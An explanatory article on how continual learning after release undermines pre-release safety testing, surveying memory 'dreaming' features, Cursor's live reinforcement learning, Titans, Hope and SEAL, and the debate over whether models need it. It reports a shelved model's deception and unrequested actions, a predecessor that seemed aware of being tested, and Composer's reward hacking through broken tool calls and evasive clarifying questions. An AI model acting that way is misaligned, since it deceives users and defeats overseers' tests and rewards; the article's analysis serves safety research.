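# Continual learning and the safety of AI systems that are tested before release

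## What does testing a model before release assume, and what is continual learning?

Continual learning is learning that lastingly changes an AI system while it is in use. People learn this way, which is why a new employee usually does the job better after six months than on the first day. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not. Their developers train a model, stop the training, test the result and release it, and the model then stays the same until they replace it. Many of the tests and safeguards in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, rely on this order. Continual learning would disturb it, because a system that keeps learning after its test may come to differ from the one that was tested.

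### From training to release

A large language model is a neural network that converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The network's weights are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic does, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights automatically in small steps, each meant to bring the model's output closer to some target.

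Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model practises predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and so learns grammar, facts and many general skills. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour by training it further on example conversations, tasks with checkable answers and ratings of its replies. Most of the training in honesty and in refusing dangerous requests happens at this stage. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

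A finished model can still respond to new information without any change to its weights, through its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. This text includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or instructions that the product adds. Each new conversation, or session, starts with a fresh window. Products also surround the model with other software, so *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them. A system can therefore change while its models stay the same.

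The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that training stops, which gives evaluators a fixed model to examine. Before release, they test what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. For alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that put the model under stress.

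Other safety work also relies on a fixed model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration that AI developers cannot yet meet with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Interpretability research aims to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal mechanisms.

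### A model that failed the test

Because testing comes before release, the developer can still decide not to release the model. OpenAI had planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

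Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the release or postponed it. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes a postponement, and adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a useful trait that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson notes that OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the failings. OpenAI therefore rejected one version but kept the expensive base model, and in November it published the system card for GPT-6.2.

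This gate controls release to the public, but the company's own staff may use a model well before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. The gate still worked for the public, because the tests revealed a bad tendency while OpenAI could still withhold the model. If a released model had acquired the same tendency in its third month of use, a test before release would not have found it.

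### Three assumptions

A test result protects users only if the tested model is the one released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a government institute that receives a model M from its developer, tests it and writes a report, after which the developer releases M. The report is informative because the institute tested the same M that the developer releases. The tested and released models can differ even without any learning, because a company could test one checkpoint and release another. Outsiders have little information about how often companies alter the models they serve.

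Testers also assume that **the model behaves the same way for every user and over time**. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this temporal and user invariance. It means that the same input always produces the same probabilities of different answers, although the answers themselves can vary because language models choose their words partly at random. In their notation, a system draws its output from a distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *x* is the input and *z* is the system's internal state, which consists of earlier exchanges, saved memories, the weights and anything else it has retained. In a frozen system, *z* keeps the value it had at release, so the probability of a harmful answer depends only on the input. In a system that learns, each exchange can change *z*, so the probability of a harmful answer to the same question may differ between March and June, or between two customers.

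Invariance doesn't guarantee that test results will hold after release, because a frozen model can still behave well in tests and badly elsewhere if its inputs reveal whether it is being tested. Pre-release evaluation therefore has this problem even without continual learning. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation.

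The remaining assumption is that **the developer chooses the last training the model receives**. During post-training, a developer can remove examples that teach bad habits, add examples of good conduct, test the model, and train it again if the results are poor. No later training overwrites the result. If a model continues training in use, its most recent training comes from whatever it encounters there, including customers' requests, web pages, and the approval or annoyance of the people it works for. Those people choose their requests to get tasks done, without considering how they might affect the model's character.

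The assumptions can fail separately. An assistant that saves notes about each customer may treat two customers differently even though its weights are the ones the developer tested. When a customer pays to train a private copy of a model, that customer takes over the final stage of the copy's training, while everyone else still uses the original. When a released model's weights change automatically, all three assumptions are in doubt at once.

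### Rival definitions of continual learning

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues take a broad view and distinguish three levels by where the change occurs. At the lowest level, a system accumulates information within one session and loses it when the session ends. At the next level, the system can also write to an external store and consult it in later sessions. This store might be a memory feature or a folder of skill files (written instructions for particular tasks). At the highest level, experience changes the system's own parameters, which usually means its weights but can also mean the way its component models connect. A system may learn at several levels at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it learns at none of these levels, whereas the term commonly means that a model's weights do not change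 while people use it.

Current models already show some of the failures relevant to continual learning within a single conversation. Their abilities can decline when the context grows very long, and over many turns they can start to comply with requests they would at first refuse. This is a reason to count what happens within a conversation as continual learning, even if that may seem too broad a use of the term.

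The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a much narrower definition. Its essay first defines continual learning as a model updating its behaviour as it meets new observations, without retraining from scratch. That definition alone would include memory features, but the essay explicitly excludes memory and document retrieval because they don't change the model's weights. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that after six months its weights differ from those of the version that evaluators examined. The essay argues that the distinction matters because someone can delete a harmful document that an assistant retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights.

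That is a real difference, but it depends on the store being small and readable. Deleting an entry helps only if someone can tell which entry caused the problem, and in a memory that has grown for months, the problem may come from many entries that each look harmless.

Another definition, common in work on AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), counts any persistent update during use as continual learning. The update may change the weights, the text that the agent carries forward, the program around the model, or the tools. Under this definition, an agent more or less either learns continually or doesn't, though some agents learn more effectively than others. An effective learner updates often, gains useful knowledge or skill efficiently, and avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Learning within a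 session is a borderline case, because a session that lasts for months may preserve a lesson for as long as anyone needs it.

The definitions sort some ordinary cases differently:

| Case | Three levels | Weights only | Any persistent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot follows a correction until the conversation ends | Yes | No | Marginal; depends on how long the session lasts |
| An assistant saves a note and uses it in later sessions | Yes | No | Yes |
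| Experience in use automatically changes a model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer trains, tests and releases a new version | No | No | No |

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether continual learning has arrived comes from this choice of definition. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, using the term to mean changes to weights, judged that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models. That is compatible with Pacchiardi and colleagues' finding that the lower two levels are in wide use and the highest is under active research. For questions of safety, lasting change during use is the more useful criterion, because a saved note can make a test result out of date even when the weights have not changed. It is still useful to distinguish weight-based learning, which changes the model's weights after release, from text-based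 learning, which leaves them fixed and stores what the system has learned as readable notes, memories or skill files.

### New versions and fine-tuning by users

Developers update even models that do not learn during use, by replacing them with new versions. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for dated updates, including an addendum for the 29 October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna. Each such update puts a new checkpoint through the same sequence as the original. If the developer tests every replacement before release, the released model is still the one that was tested, even if replacements come every day. However, thorough tests take time, and a developer in a hurry may shorten them.

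Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples, and some companies let customers do it. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude it from continual learning, as they do new versions of a model, because it is a single deliberate act and lacks continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. Evaluators can also prepare for it before release by fine-tuning a copy of the model, or by testing a copy that has not yet had its safety training, to estimate what a customer's fine-tuning might bring out. The company can screen a dataset that a customer submits all at once, but it has no such single opportunity when a system learns from one conversation after another.

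### Bounded, legible, shared

Three properties of a continually learning system's updates affect how useful a pre-release test remains, and each is a matter of degree.

An update is bounded if it cannot carry the system further than a set distance from the tested version. Adding a short file of preferences to a model with fixed weights is nearly bounded. Weight changes that accumulate without limit are not bounded, and after enough of them the original test results may barely apply to the current system. The distance is hard to measure because a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behavior. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators might require limits on drift (change away from the tested version), but concedes that the idea is not fully developed.

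An update is legible if people or monitoring tools can read its content, as they can with a note saying that a customer prefers short answers. Present tools cannot do this for a slight shift in a billion weights. Legibility therefore mostly depends on whether a system learns through text or through its weights, but some experimental memories outside the model store their contents as lists of numbers that no person can read. A system with such a memory may keep its weights fixed and still learn things that its overseers cannot inspect.

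Finally, updates may be individual or shared. What a system learns from one customer can stay with that customer or enter a single memory or model that serves everybody. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that both external stores and weight changes allow either arrangement. Individual learning confines a bad lesson to one customer's system, but it produces far more diverging systems than any evaluator could test one by one. Shared learning leaves only one system to test, but a bad lesson reaches every user with the next update.

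## How do AI systems learn after release today?

Most AI products that learn after release do so by saving text notes about earlier work or conversations and later adding them to the model's context window. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its own model several times a day on data from customers' use. Models whose weights change as they process input are still experimental, and most are small.

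### Notes and skill files

The simplest store is a file that an agent reads at the start of every session. Suppose a coding agent spends an hour discovering that a project's tests fail unless the database is already running. If it adds this to the file, the next session begins with that note in the context window, and the agent starts the database first. Skill files store whole procedures, and the agent opens one only when a task calls for it, which saves room in the context window. Anyone with access to the project can read, correct or delete these files.

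*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how soon weight-based learning might arrive, compares this arrangement to the notebook of a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new long-term memories. The notes help, but the model must find the relevant ones, and its context window limits how much it can use at once. An agent's memory also accumulates duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions, according to *Dreams*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude.

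### Dreaming in Claude and ChatGPT

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now tidy such memories with a background process called dreaming. Anthropic introduced its version in May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, a service on which other companies run agents built on Claude. These agents write to a memory store as they work. A dream is a separate job that takes one store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns that can't be seen in any single session, such as a mistake that several agents kept making. The job takes minutes to tens of minutes and produces a new store. It leaves the old one unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

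Developers can let a dream update the memory automatically or require someone to review the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Review makes dreaming a gated update, meaning one that takes effect only after it passes a check. If the updates are automatic, people can still read the notes, but agents may act on them before anyone reads them.

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests once they could remember things like workarounds for awkward file types. Anthropic does not give the starting completion rate. An agent that kept failing because it lacked one workaround could improve a lot from a single note, so the figure is better evidence that notes remove recurring obstacles than that they build general skill. The feature was still a research preview in October 2026,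 according to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of personal notes on the product.

OpenAI's version serves individual ChatGPT users. The first ChatGPT memory, released in April 2024, mostly saved facts when users asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats. OpenAI began releasing a much stronger version on 4 June 2026, according to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It's About to Put Models to Sleep*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the new process combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. For example, if a memory says the user is going to Singapore in July, the process changes it after the trip to say the user went there. OpenAI also made it practical to offer the feature to free users by cutting the computation needed to serve them about fivefold.

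Users can read and correct a summary of what the process has written, and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise. Anthropic lets its developers open the whole store, whereas a summary may omit a detail that still affects ChatGPT's answers. Revisions also take effect automatically, so users can only correct a mistake afterwards.

### Retraining on live use

Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as the AI news site Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn*. But Cursor has built a system that uses users' reactions to update the weights of its coding model, Composer, after a delay of some hours. Cursor described the method in March 2026.

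The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which gives a model's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually train coding models this way before release, in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on real use avoids the need to simulate the user.

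Each cycle begins with the version of the model that customers are using. Cursor's software records their reactions over billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and converts them into rewards. The company then uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights and runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The process takes about five hours. Speed matters because the feedback should come from the same model that Cursor is training. Feedback on an older version can push a behaviour past the point where more of it helps.

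Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but the company can run the cycle several times a day.

The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so on hard tasks Composer was penalized for valid attempts that failed but not for broken calls. It began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

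The other case was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Composer learned to do this when an edit was risky. Good programmers also ask questions, so no single reply looked wrong. But nothing in the reward stopped the trend, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

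Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step from data collection to scoring may contain a flaw. They argue that live training also makes hacking easier to discover, because real users complain when a model cheats, while in a simulation the model gets a higher score. This holds for tricks that users dislike, but if a model learned to flatter users or hide its errors, users might be more satisfied, and the training would reinforce the habit.

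Cursor's system is a borderline case of continual learning. Customers always use a frozen checkpoint that the company has tested, but the five-hour update cycle leaves little time for tests, and the model's most recent training comes from customers' reactions. The updates are gated and shared by all users, but they are not legible, meaning that people can't read an update to see what the model learned.

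### A memory that changes as it reads

Researchers have also built models that change some of their own weights while processing text. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention, the standard mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, with a long-term memory. Attention is precise, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, so Titans applies it only to a limited stretch at a time. The long-term memory is a small neural network whose weights change with the input.

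The memory practises a simple task. From each token's vector *x*ₜ (a list of numbers that represents the token), the model computes a key *k*ₜ and a value *v*ₜ. The key works like a label on a folder and the value like its contents. The memory *M* should return the value when it receives the key, and its error is the squared distance between what it returns and the correct value:

ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ) = ‖*M*ₜ₋₁(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖²

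Two equations then update the memory:

*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ) *M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction that would increase the error fastest, so the update moves the memory's weights the other way, by an amount that *θ*ₜ controls. An unexpected input produces a large gradient and therefore a large change. The momentum term *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ carries over part of the previous change, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising passage. The forgetting term *α*ₜ shrinks the old weights to make room. The memory keeps everything when *α*ₜ = 0 and erases everything it held before when *α*ₜ = 1.

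Suppose a memory has a single weight of 0.5, which it multiplies by each key. A new pair arrives with key 2 and value 3. The memory returns 1, so the error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With *θ* = 0.05, the new input contributes +0.4. If the previous change was 0.1 and *η* = 0.5, momentum adds 0.05, for a total change of 0.45. With *α* = 0.1, the old weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45. Adding the total change gives a new weight of 0.9. The memory now returns 1.8 for the same key, and the error has fallen from 4 to 1.44.

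Ordinary training before release teaches the model how to compute the keys and values and how to set *η*, *θ* and *α* for each input. During use, those learned rules and the attention weights stay fixed, and only the memory changes. The models had 170 million to 760 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. On three versions of a test that hides a piece of information in 16,000 tokens of text, one Titans design retrieved it 95% to 98% of the time. Mamba2, a design that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state, never exceeded 5.4% at that length. Removing the memory module's forgetting term lowered accuracy on another long-text test from 92.7% to 85.6%.

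These tests measure recall within one long text. Titans would keep what it learned after a session only if its operator saved the memory's weights. Some evidence also suggests that the memory cannot do much by itself. Google published no code with the original paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own small version for *Titans Revisited*. The memory helped when they trained it together with the rest of the model. When they froze the rest and let only the memory change on new text, accuracy barely moved for 50 passes through the data and then slowly declined. They suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. Even at its best, their model predicted only about 5% of missing words correctly, so the result may not apply to larger models.

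### Layers that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of memory in a standard language model. Attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the text leaves the context window. The feedforward layers hold much of what the model learned in training and do not change during use. The paper assigns attention an infinite update frequency and the feedforward layers a frequency of zero.

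The researchers' own design, Hope, covers the range between these extremes. It replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block keeps its weights fixed while it processes a chunk of text, then updates them once at the end. Blocks with shorter chunks adapt faster but overwrite what they learned sooner. If a fast block loses something, the model may be able to recover part of it from a slower one. Hope also replaces attention with a version of the Titans memory that can modify its own rules for storing information.

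The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters. In other experiments, the researchers replaced only the feedforward layers of an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters and kept its standard attention. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang. A model that relied on its context window lost much of the first language when it was given the second. The modified model, with blocks that updated at three different speeds, did almost as well as if it had learned only one language. Standard attention still did better than Hope at recalling details from short texts, so the new blocks may be more useful alongside attention than in place of it.

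### Training data that a model writes for itself

Both Titans and Hope need a new architecture. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) instead describes SEAL, a method for teaching ordinary models to write their own training material. Given a passage, the model lists facts that follow from it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on this list, called a self-edit, adjusting only a small set of added weights (a technique known as LoRA). The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers reward self-edits that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

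The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone, which taught it almost nothing. Training on notes it wrote before reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.7%, while notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. After reinforcement learning, the small model's own notes raised it to 47.0%. When the model had to learn from 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%.

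In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without the reinforcement learning. However, the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because they knew some combination of settings would solve them. SEAL is also slow to train, since scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and it needs questions with known answers, so a company could not simply train a model with it on a year of customer conversations.

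When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages.

### Catastrophic forgetting

This decline is a mild form of catastrophic forgetting, which happens because a neural network stores many things in the same weights. A training step changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current example, even if those weights also store something else. In the one-weight memory, the original weight of 0.5 gave exactly the right answer for an older pair with key 1 and value 0.5. After the update, the memory returns 0.9 for that key. A real network has billions of weights, and training can often find a change that suits both old and new material, but only if the training data includes both. The traditional remedy is therefore replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Replay takes more computation as the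 amount of old material grows.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to confine each lesson to weights that little else depends on. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced one feedforward layer with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. For a new fact, they ranked the slots by a formula borrowed from document search:

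score(*i*) = (slot *i*'s share of all uses in this batch) × log[(|*B*| + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + 1)]

Here *B* is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and *n*ᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot *i*. The logarithm is about 0.001 for a slot that 999 batches use and about 4.6 for a slot that only nine use. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to slots that the new fact uses heavily and general text rarely uses. Training then changed the 500 highest-scoring slots and left the rest of the model unchanged.

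The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and measured how well it could still answer a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) later added such slots to models that had already finished pre-training and again found little forgetting. A developer could therefore add the slots to an existing model instead of building a new one.

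Forgetting may also be a smaller problem for the largest models than these figures suggest. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Larger models have more room to store new material separately, and models with extensive pre-training forget less. The essay argues that scale and pre-training have substantially reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Most of this evidence concerns knowledge and skills, so separate tests are needed to establish whether a model's safety training survives equally well.

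### The cost of separate weights

Even if forgetting were solved, it would be expensive to serve each customer a model with its own weights. A chip must read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, which takes time. When many customers use the same weights, the operator can batch their requests so that one reading serves them all. If every customer has different weights, the chip must read each set separately, and most of this saving disappears. The weights also take up storage. A model with 8 billion parameters occupies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies for a million users would need 16 million gigabytes. Text notes avoid both problems, because customers with different notes can still share one model.

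The expense of updating a model's weights depends on how many of them change. Titans alters only its memory network, while almost all of Hope's parameters can change in a session. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes about half a million parameters per update, so a personal set of changes could be fairly small. Learning during use also adds computation, because the system must calculate gradients as well as answers. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that weight-based learning will first appear where a developer can compute updates separately and share them among many users, or where a company will pay for its own continually trained copy. Cursor already shares updates among its users in this way, and is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

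The same essay reports that no frontier model learns through its weights during use, and no such release from a leading laboratory was publicly known by early December 2026. Some recent research moves the learning to a separate phase. *Language Models Need Sleep*, a June 2026 paper by researchers affiliated with Google, proposes that a model should transfer recent knowledge into more stable weights while offline and then rehearse it on examples it generates itself, according to Turing Post. This offline phase would also give a developer time to test the changed model before anyone used it. But another June 2026 paper found that agents that repeatedly absorb their own experience can get worse with each cycle.

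## Is continual learning the capability that AI still lacks?

The best AI models still learn after release mainly by taking notes, and people disagree about how much this matters. Some researchers and commentators think that notes cannot replace the way people improve with practice, and that AI will not do whole jobs until experience can change its weights. Others expect longer context windows, better notes and a new model every few months to have much the same effect. The debate has run since mid-2025, and AI has changed enough since then to test some of the claims.

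### The saxophone lesson

The best-known argument that AI still lacks continual learning comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). He spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but it did not improve. A human editor who began at that level would notice small mistakes, learn what the audience liked and get better, whereas Patel could only rewrite the model's instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a line of beginners, each of whom plays once, fails, and leaves written advice for the next. He argued that even the best advice would not let a beginner play Charlie Parker at the first attempt.

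Models did learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but this learning was lost when the session ended. Summaries of earlier work left out too much. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary did not include the reason for it. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

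Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also points to AI companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily learn this with the right training. But the training would have to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task would need another training program. Employers value people partly because they can learn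 such tasks without a special training program for each.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the gap is major, according to Transformer. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined a system like a very able student that would learn each occupation after release, by doing it.

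David Silver and Rich Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, made a broader case in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expecting AI agents to learn increasingly from their own long-running experience and less from what people have written. Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to build such agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always need updating.

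In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured this gap as part of a proposed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). They divided general intelligence into broad domains and scored models on each. Long-term memory storage was the only domain in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. These scores show that the models lacked the ability, but not how much useful work depends on it, because a model can lack one ability without being held back in the others.

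### Can a model learn a new field from its context window?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, gives a reason why notes might fail in principle. He distinguishes information, such as the location of a file, from knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about the world. Notes can preserve information, but he thinks knowledge has to be in the weights.

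Byrnes's main example is a thought experiment. A developer removes all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices), and everything that depends on it, from the text used to train a language model. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and asks it to solve hard problems that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail.

The reason is how a model produces text. For each token, the input goes through the layers once, in order, which is called a forward pass. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In linear algebra, eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. The model would have to build up all of these ideas within one pass to write a single useful token. For the next token it would start again with the same weights, and the textbook would be as baffling as before.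 Any notes it had written would in effect be extra pages of the textbook. A student with the same books would also be lost on the first day, but her brain would change as she studied, and after some weeks she would understand them.

A commenter on the essay objected that written notes do more than this. When a model writes a token, the result of its last layer returns to its first layer, so a long chain of reasoning can have far more steps than one pass. With enough reinforcement learning, a model might learn to write explanations that its early layers absorb quickly, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought further scaling could plausibly improve it.

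Nobody has tested how many new, interdependent ideas a model can handle without a change to its weights, so both sides are relying on predictions. An unfamiliar software library may contain only a few such ideas, while a new branch of mathematics may contain hundreds. Byrnes himself warns readers not to conclude that language models could never become superintelligent.

### Reading instead of practising

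Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that reading can replace much of what people learn through practice. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context window and starts work. He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He added that Claude Code's customers seldom complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year.

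Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it means that a model with the right text doesn't need the six months of learning on the job. Asked about a video editor who has spent half a year learning Patel's taste, Amodei suggested that an AI could study all the past interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions, and put questions to the staff. The disagreement then depends on how much of an experienced worker's skill has been recorded. An edit history shows which cuts the editor made, but it may not show why, or which alternatives the editor rejected.

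In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that Patel had given up too early. He suggested loading a set of past edits at the start of each session, and adding a comment in the code to explain why an optimisation should stay. He also pointed out that employers may invest in a new employee for years before that person becomes profitable, and that hardly anyone has put comparable effort into preparing an AI system for one role.

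Some observers adopted this position after using newer models. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 searched his old projects before starting a new one, found that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier, and planned for it. Ball thought this was hard to distinguish from learning on the job. The economist Samuel Hammond argued that month that a long context already makes a model behave as if its weights had changed, and that companies may gain little from actually changing the weights while they keep releasing smarter models. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that draws clever people away from more useful work.

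*Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long a model could keep adding notes to its context window before running out of space. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model needs half of them free for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits and compresses the notes. If the notes grew by only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. The figures are invented, and the essay treats them as pessimistic because most notes could point to longer documents stored elsewhere.

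According to the essay, models' present memories are weak because they are hard to write. A model writing a note has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know and how that copy will react to the note. Developers could train this skill directly by having one copy write notes, giving them to new copies working on similar and dissimilar tasks, and rewarding the first copy according to how well the new copies do. The essay acknowledges that notes supply information without making the model more intelligent, and that greater intelligence would have to wait for the next release.

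### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of Patel's case but disagreed that machine learning is fundamentally different from human learning. In his reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, he suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning also does. Models are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but both abilities are improving. He thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, but that no company had yet made this easy for customers.

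Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of continual learning was usually what held AI back. In mid-2025, agents could not match programmers who had three hours for a task. He attributed this mostly to confusion and poor planning, since a person who doesn't know the codebase can still do a lot in three hours.

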